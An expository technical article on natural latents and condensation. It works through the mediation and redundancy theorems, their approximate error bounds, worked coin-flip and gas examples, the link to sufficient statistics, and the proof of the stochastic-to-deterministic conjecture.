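The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. To prove the exact case for discrete variables, let p be the probability that Λ′ = v given Λ = λ. Since Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), p is also the probability that both functions equal v. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given λ, so this joint probability is the product of the probabilities that each function equals v, which are both p. Hence p = p², so p is 0 or 1. This holds for every v, so each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

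In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's measure of how far mediation fails comes to I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) for two observables. For redundancy, they use the conditional entropies H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). The theorem then becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate theorem by manipulating network diagrams, but standard identities are enough. We first split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

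H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), because additional knowledge never increases entropy on average. For the other term, we include X₂ alongside Λ′, which can only increase the information about X₁, and apply the chain rule:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).

The final term is at most H(Λ′ | Λ, X₂), which is at most H(Λ′ | X₂). Adding these bounds gives the result. No term in the bound involves both latents, so the bound holds for any joint distribution of Λ and Λ′ that is consistent with the two models.

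A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because it is redundant and so every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it mediates and so determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same observables are therefore functions of each other, so they contain the same information under different labels. If the conditions hold only approximately, each latent has low entropy given the other.

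Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties would lead different minds to the same latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel would benefit from using the smallest mediator. One that must keep working when individual inputs are unreliable would tend to track redundant information. This is plausible, but the theorems don't show that any particular learning process produces natural latents.

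### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose Alice's latent Λ_A mediates. The translation theorem shows that Λ_A is natural if and only if it is a function of every latent Bob could use that also mediates, given that his predictions match hers. The minimality result above, with Bob's latent as the other mediator, proves that Λ_A is such a function when it is natural.

The "only if" part holds because Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is fixed once we condition on it, so it is then independent of X₂, and Bob's latent mediates. Alice's guarantee covers this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally choose X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. Since Λ_A mediates by assumption, it is a natural latent. The same argument works approximately. If Alice's guarantee is that H(Λ_A | Λ_B) is at most ε for every choice Bob might make,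 then both of her redundancy errors are at most ε.

The theorem needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of any latent Bob might choose but carries no information. The "only if" part also depends on allowing Bob odd choices, such as a latent that copies one of the observables, which is hardly a concept. If Alice knew that Bob's latents were more restricted, she might have the same guarantee without a natural latent.

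Wentworth and Lorell apply the result to scientific theories as well as to communication. A physicist whose concepts are natural latents over two parts of the world can expect to recover them from any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains their interaction. However, the function that recovers them may be impractical to compute. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already raised this objection to the information-theoretic approach, with the example of a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to perform but infeasible to undo. If Bob's latent were a scrambled copy of Alice's, it would contain the same information, but she would have no practical way to read it.

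### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through the error bound with a coin whose bias, Λ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times to produce a first batch, X₁, then another 1,000 times to produce a second, X₂. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which is heads if at least half of the flips are heads.

The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ′ | X₁) is also zero. The second batch usually has the same median, and H(Λ′ | X₂) is 0.058 bits. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so about 6 per cent of possible biases are too close to one half for the second batch to determine the first batch's median. In those cases the uncertainty is up to one bit, which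 gives roughly 0.06 bits overall.

If we use the larger redundancy error for both batches, the theorem bounds H(Λ′ | Λ) by 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate gives a tighter bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. This is close to the true value, which a direct calculation puts at about 0.041 bits.

The median is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate. If both medians are heads, the bias could still be 0.55 or 0.95, so the number of heads in one batch helps predict the number in the other.

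### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is a gas in equilibrium, divided into small chunks that each contain a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Because of chaos, the detailed states of chunks that aren't too close together should be approximately independent given the temperature, so temperature also mediates between them. They therefore expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent, but they offer this as intuition and do not calculate the errors.

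The errors depend on how precisely we state the temperature. In a chunk of a trillion molecules, the average energy per molecule fluctuates by about one part in a million. If we round the temperature to four digits, nearly every chunk gives the same value, so redundancy is almost exact. But two chunks share information about the next couple of digits, which the rounded temperature doesn't explain, so mediation is worse. Keeping more digits improves mediation but weakens redundancy, because the chunks' rounded temperatures differ more often.

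The observables can also be the states of one system at two times. Suppose one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period, while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. Both states then give the same estimate of the conserved component, and they are approximately independent given its value, so the component should be an approximate natural latent. This resembles the Telephone Theorem's picture of a gas, but over a finite time.

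### When predictions agree only approximately

The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the distribution of the observables, which real agents would rarely do. Wentworth and Lorell had raised this weakness in 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

A tiny disagreement between agents can matter. Suppose, for example, that Alice believes two files, each containing a billion random bits, are independent. Bob agrees, except that he sees a one-in-a-million chance that the second file is a copy of the first. The KL divergence of Alice's distribution from Bob's is less than 0.000002 bits. For Alice, a constant is a natural latent, since there is no correlation to explain. Bob can use a latent that records whether the second file is a copy and, if so, what it contains. This latent mediates exactly, and it is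 almost perfectly redundant because either file alone makes Bob nearly certain that there was no copying, leaving only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the latent.

Yet Bob's latent has an entropy of about 1,000 bits, because a billion bits have a one-in-a-million chance of being copied. Alice's constant contains none of that information, so Bob's latent isn't approximately a function of hers. The KL divergence in the other direction, of Bob's distribution from Alice's, is also about 1,000 bits, so a stricter measure of agreement would reveal the difference. Wentworth has acknowledged that the 2025 theorems are not always robust to approximate agreement, and suggested that a version of natural latents based on the lengths of computer programs could partly avoid the problem.

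## Where does the analogy between sufficient statistics and natural latents hold, and where does it fail?

An exact natural latent is a sufficient statistic in the strict sense, once we treat one observable as the data and the other as the unknown. Let Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) be an exact natural latent over two discrete observables. Knowing x₂ fixes the value of Λ. If f₁(x₁) differs from f₂(x₂), then x₁ and x₂ cannot occur together, and P(x₁ | x₂) is zero. If the two agree, mediation means that x₂ tells us nothing about X₁ beyond the value of Λ, so the probability is P(x₁ | Λ = f₁(x₁)). One formula covers both cases:

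P(x₁ | x₂) = g(f₁(x₁), x₂) h(x₁).

Here g(t, x₂) is 1 if t = f₂(x₂) and 0 otherwise, and h(x₁) is P(x₁ | Λ = f₁(x₁)). This is a Fisher–Neyman factorization with X₂ in place of θ, so f₁(X₁) is sufficient for X₂. It is also minimal, because we can compute Λ from any sufficient statistic. Such a statistic determines the posterior for X₂ given x₁, which puts all its weight on values with f₂(x₂) = f₁(x₁). Different values of Λ therefore give different posteriors, so we can compute Λ from the posterior. By symmetry, f₂(X₂) is the minimal sufficient statistic of X₂ about X₁.

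| Classical statistics | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| Data x | X₁ |
| Parameter θ | X₂ |
| Statistic T(x) | f₁(X₁) |
| Sufficiency: x and θ are independent given T | Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ |
| Minimality: every sufficient statistic determines T | Follows from mediation and redundancy |
| No counterpart | X₂ alone also determines Λ |

In classical terms, requiring X₂ to determine Λ would mean that the data determine some function of the parameter with certainty. Ten coin flips never determine such a function of the coin's bias unless the bias has only a few possible values.

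Without this requirement, each observable still has a minimal sufficient statistic for the other, but the two statistics may be different variables. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2022) proved in *Trimming the Independent Fat* that replacing both observables with these statistics at once preserves their mutual information. Let W be the statistic computed from X₁ and Z the one computed from X₂. Sufficiency of W gives I(W; X₂) = I(X₁; X₂). Given Z, X₂ is independent of X₁ and therefore of W, which is a function of X₁. Hence I(W; Z) = I(W; X₂) = I(X₁; X₂).

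For two batches of ten flips of a coin with unknown bias, W and Z are the numbers of heads in the two batches. They contain all the information that one batch gives about the other, but they are usually unequal, so neither is a natural latent. An exact natural latent exists precisely when W and Z are relabellings of each other. If they are, W can be computed from either observable and mediates between them. If a natural latent exists, the derivation above shows that W and Z are both relabellings of it. James and colleagues extended their result to three variables and conjectured that it holds for any number of them.

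### What the analogy leaves out

A minimal sufficient statistic always exists for discrete data, because the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic, but a natural latent may not exist, even approximately. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a noisy copy that matches it 90 per cent of the time, like the coins in the last section. X₁ is its own minimal sufficient statistic for predicting X₂, but as a latent it has the same redundancy error as before, 0.47 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.53 bits.

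No other function of the two bits has a total error below 0.47 bits. In a two-by-two table of the four possible outcomes, each cell has one neighbour in its row and one in its column, so the cells form a ring. A function that isn't constant splits this ring into at least two pieces, which takes at least two cuts. Each cut separates two outcomes that share a value of X₁ or X₂ and adds half of 0.47 bits to the redundancy errors.

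The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem doesn't carry over to exact natural latents either, because it requires the range of possible values of X₁ to be the same for every value of X₂. The factor g is either 0 or 1, so this range changes with X₂. If every x₁ were possible with every x₂, g would always be 1 and Λ would be constant. The theorem can apply to a coin whose bias lies strictly between 0 and 1, because every sequence of flips is possible whatever the bias, but the bias is at best an approximate natural latent.

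A natural latent also combines two roles that statistics separates. It has to mediate between variables, making them independent as a parameter does, and be computable from them like a statistic. A coin's bias is a parameter. The flips are independent given the bias, but we can't compute it exactly from any finite number of them. The number of heads is a statistic, which we can compute, but the flips aren't independent given that number. If we know that ten flips gave seven heads, the first nine flips determine the tenth. With two long batches of flips, the proportion of heads in either batch nearly fills both roles, because it is close to the bias.

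Batch length matters because natural latents depend on how we divide the world into observables. The number of heads in 2,000 flips is sufficient for the bias however we group the flips. But if each flip is a separate observable, the bias is far from redundant. With a uniform prior, one flip provides about 0.28 bits of information about the bias, while a batch of 1,000 provides about 4.4. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a die, where any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. Their error bound grows with the number of observables, so they recommend treating the rolls as two groups of 500.

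A natural latent also doesn't determine how a mind encodes the information it contains. Minimal sufficient statistics are also unique only up to relabelling, but this causes no problem in statistics because the person using the summary knows the function that produced it. Alice doesn't know how Bob's mind encodes information. *Natural Abstractions* therefore separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information describes those abstractions. The evidence it cites for the first claim is mixed. Different image networks often develop similar circuits, but networks trained on group-composition tasks learned different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

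### Can a function of the data replace a random latent?

So far, redundancy has meant that each observable nearly determines the latent. A coin's bias doesn't meet this definition even with long batches, because its later digits remain unknown. Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition, under which Λ only has to be independent of X₂ given X₁, and of X₁ given X₂. Each observable then gives as much information about Λ as both together. A latent that mediates and meets this looser definition is a stochastic natural latent, and one that mediates and meets the stricter definition is a deterministic natural latent.

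Two batches of 1,000 coin flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias has zero mediation error. Adding a second batch halves the variance of our estimate of the bias, which provides about 0.5 bits of new information, so each of the two redundancy errors is about 0.5 bits. The total error is about 1 bit, compared with 3.9 bits for a constant latent.

The stochastic conditions are easier to look for in data, because they only require that each of three variables mediate between the other two. But a stochastic latent can contain any amount of irrelevant noise, so two such latents need not be functions of each other, which weakens the guarantee of translation between agents. If for every stochastic natural latent there were a deterministic one of similar quality, researchers could search for stochastic latents and reason about deterministic ones.

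If Λ is a natural latent with zero error, its posterior given the observables is always a deterministic natural latent. X₁, X₂ and the pair of them all give the same posterior, so it is a function of either observable alone. The observables are also independent given its value.

When the conditions for a natural latent hold only approximately, a random latent can have a lower total error than any function of the data. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched numerically for the best latents over pairs of bits. For fair bits that are strongly correlated, the best stochastic latent they found usually takes the bits' shared value when they agree and is a coin toss when they differ. In the noisy-copy example, it should take the shared value about 96 per cent of the time. The mediation error is then 0.06 bits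 and each redundancy error is about 0.105 bits, for a total of 0.27 bits. The best function of the data has a total error of 0.47 bits, 1.75 times as much. Across all correlations between fair bits, this ratio peaks at about 1.82.

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the ratio is always modest. That August they published their own proof, in which errors of at most ε in the stochastic latent became errors of at most about 9ε in the deterministic one. The first step replaced Λ with a new value drawn from its distribution given just one of the observables. This made one redundancy condition exact and supposedly increased the errors in the other conditions only slightly. The second step merged latent values that could arise from the same data, leaving a function of one observable.

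Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof before they found that the redrawing step was invalid. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the step's error could be arbitrarily large. By then Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten their paper on natural latents around the deterministic version, believing that this lost no generality. The paper's theorems about translation still held, because their proofs don't use the conversion, but it was no longer clear how many situations they covered.

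Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the result themselves. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood pointed out that one can always choose a constant latent or a copy of either observable, so some deterministic latent has a total error no greater than the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. A reader showed that this bound does not hold in general. Suppose two strings of 2k random bits have the same first half and independent second halves. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet all three quantities equal k bits.

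In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the data such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)].

The constant C is the same for all distributions. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771, and follow-up work reduced this to 698 and then to 96. An example shows that C must be at least 1.948. A further Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

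The theorem settles the question in principle, but its constant of 96 is too large to be useful in small examples. For the two batches of flips, the bias has a total error of 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a function of the data with an error of at most 96 bits. Even a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. The guarantee is informative only when the observables share more than 96 bits for each bit of error in the stochastic latent. Lorell expects the true constant to be around 2, which would make the theorem much more widely useful, and would also like a proof that shows how to construct Γ.

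The theorem adds the three errors together because a version that controls them separately is false. In the noisy-copy example, let Λ equal X₁ with probability 0.01 and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 99 per cent of 0.53 bits, and its redundancy errors total only 0.0047 bits. No function of the data comes close to matching Λ on both. A constant has slightly more mediation error, and any other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as large as those of Λ. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller probability makes this ratio as large as we like. The gap arises because a random latent can mix copying X₁ with being blank in any proportion, which a function of the data cannot do. Adding the errors avoids the problem because Λ still has a total error of 0.53 bits, which is more than the 0.47 bits from copying X₁.

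### Several latents at once

A single natural latent over all observables cannot represent information that only some of them share, and real systems often contain such information. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows many latents, each attached to its own set of observables. Abram Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk where clerks keep answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to keep the total amount of fetched text small. Information that helps with several questions should therefore be in one notebook with several tags.

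Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two equally likely words on that topic. Each word contains two bits, but any two words together contain only three, because they share the topic. If we store every word separately, answering a question about the first two words takes four bits. If we store the topic once, tagged for all three words, and add one bit for each word, the same question takes three. If we tag the topic for only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and the question takes four bits again.

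The topic is also an exact natural latent, because any word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. Now suppose that a second coin decides whether the second and third words are both in red ink or both in black, while the first is always in pencil. The words are no longer independent given the topic, since the second and third share an ink colour. They are independent given both the topic and the colour, but the first word doesn't reveal the colour, so the three words have no exact natural latent. Condensation stores the colour as a separate latent with tags for the second and third words, and answering any question then takes exactly as many bits as the answer contains.

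Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. It requires every latent to be a function of each observable it is attached to, which is the redundancy condition applied to one set of observables at a time. Two perfect condensations of the same observables must agree in this sense: for any set of observables, the latents attached to that set or to a larger set containing it in one condensation jointly determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa.

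In March 2026 Gillen and Chiang worked out how natural latents and condensation are related. A natural latent gives a condensation with one shared latent at the top and the remaining detail of each observable below it, with at most twice the error. In the other direction, all the latents in a condensation that are attached to more than one observable together mediate between the observables, but recovering them may require all the observables except one. In the example of the three words, these latents are the topic and the ink colour, and any two words reveal both. Together, the shared latents form a natural latent in the full sense if nearly all the shared information is common to every observable. The agreement theorem for condensation then implies that exact natural latents are unique.

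Condensation still depends on the choice of observables. Demski reports that Eisenstat used the term "given variables" instead of "observables", partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Kirchner had the same problem when scoring features from small language models, with word positions as the variables. Openings of children's stories had shared structure, such as the phrase "once upon a time", but on random 12-token passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each token separately. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of positions as variables and suggests that grammatical units might work better. These experiments ranked methods by score but didn't test whether two good condensations agree.

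Perfect condensation is rare, and Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers it largely an open question which realistic distributions come close enough. One test case is a random walk, where we can use the position at a chosen time as a latent for the surrounding period, then split the period at that time and repeat the process in each part. Splitting the walk at different times gives different latents, and the two sets don't match one to one. Eisenstat expects a weaker correspondence, in which a few latents from one set determine each latent in the other with reasonable confidence.
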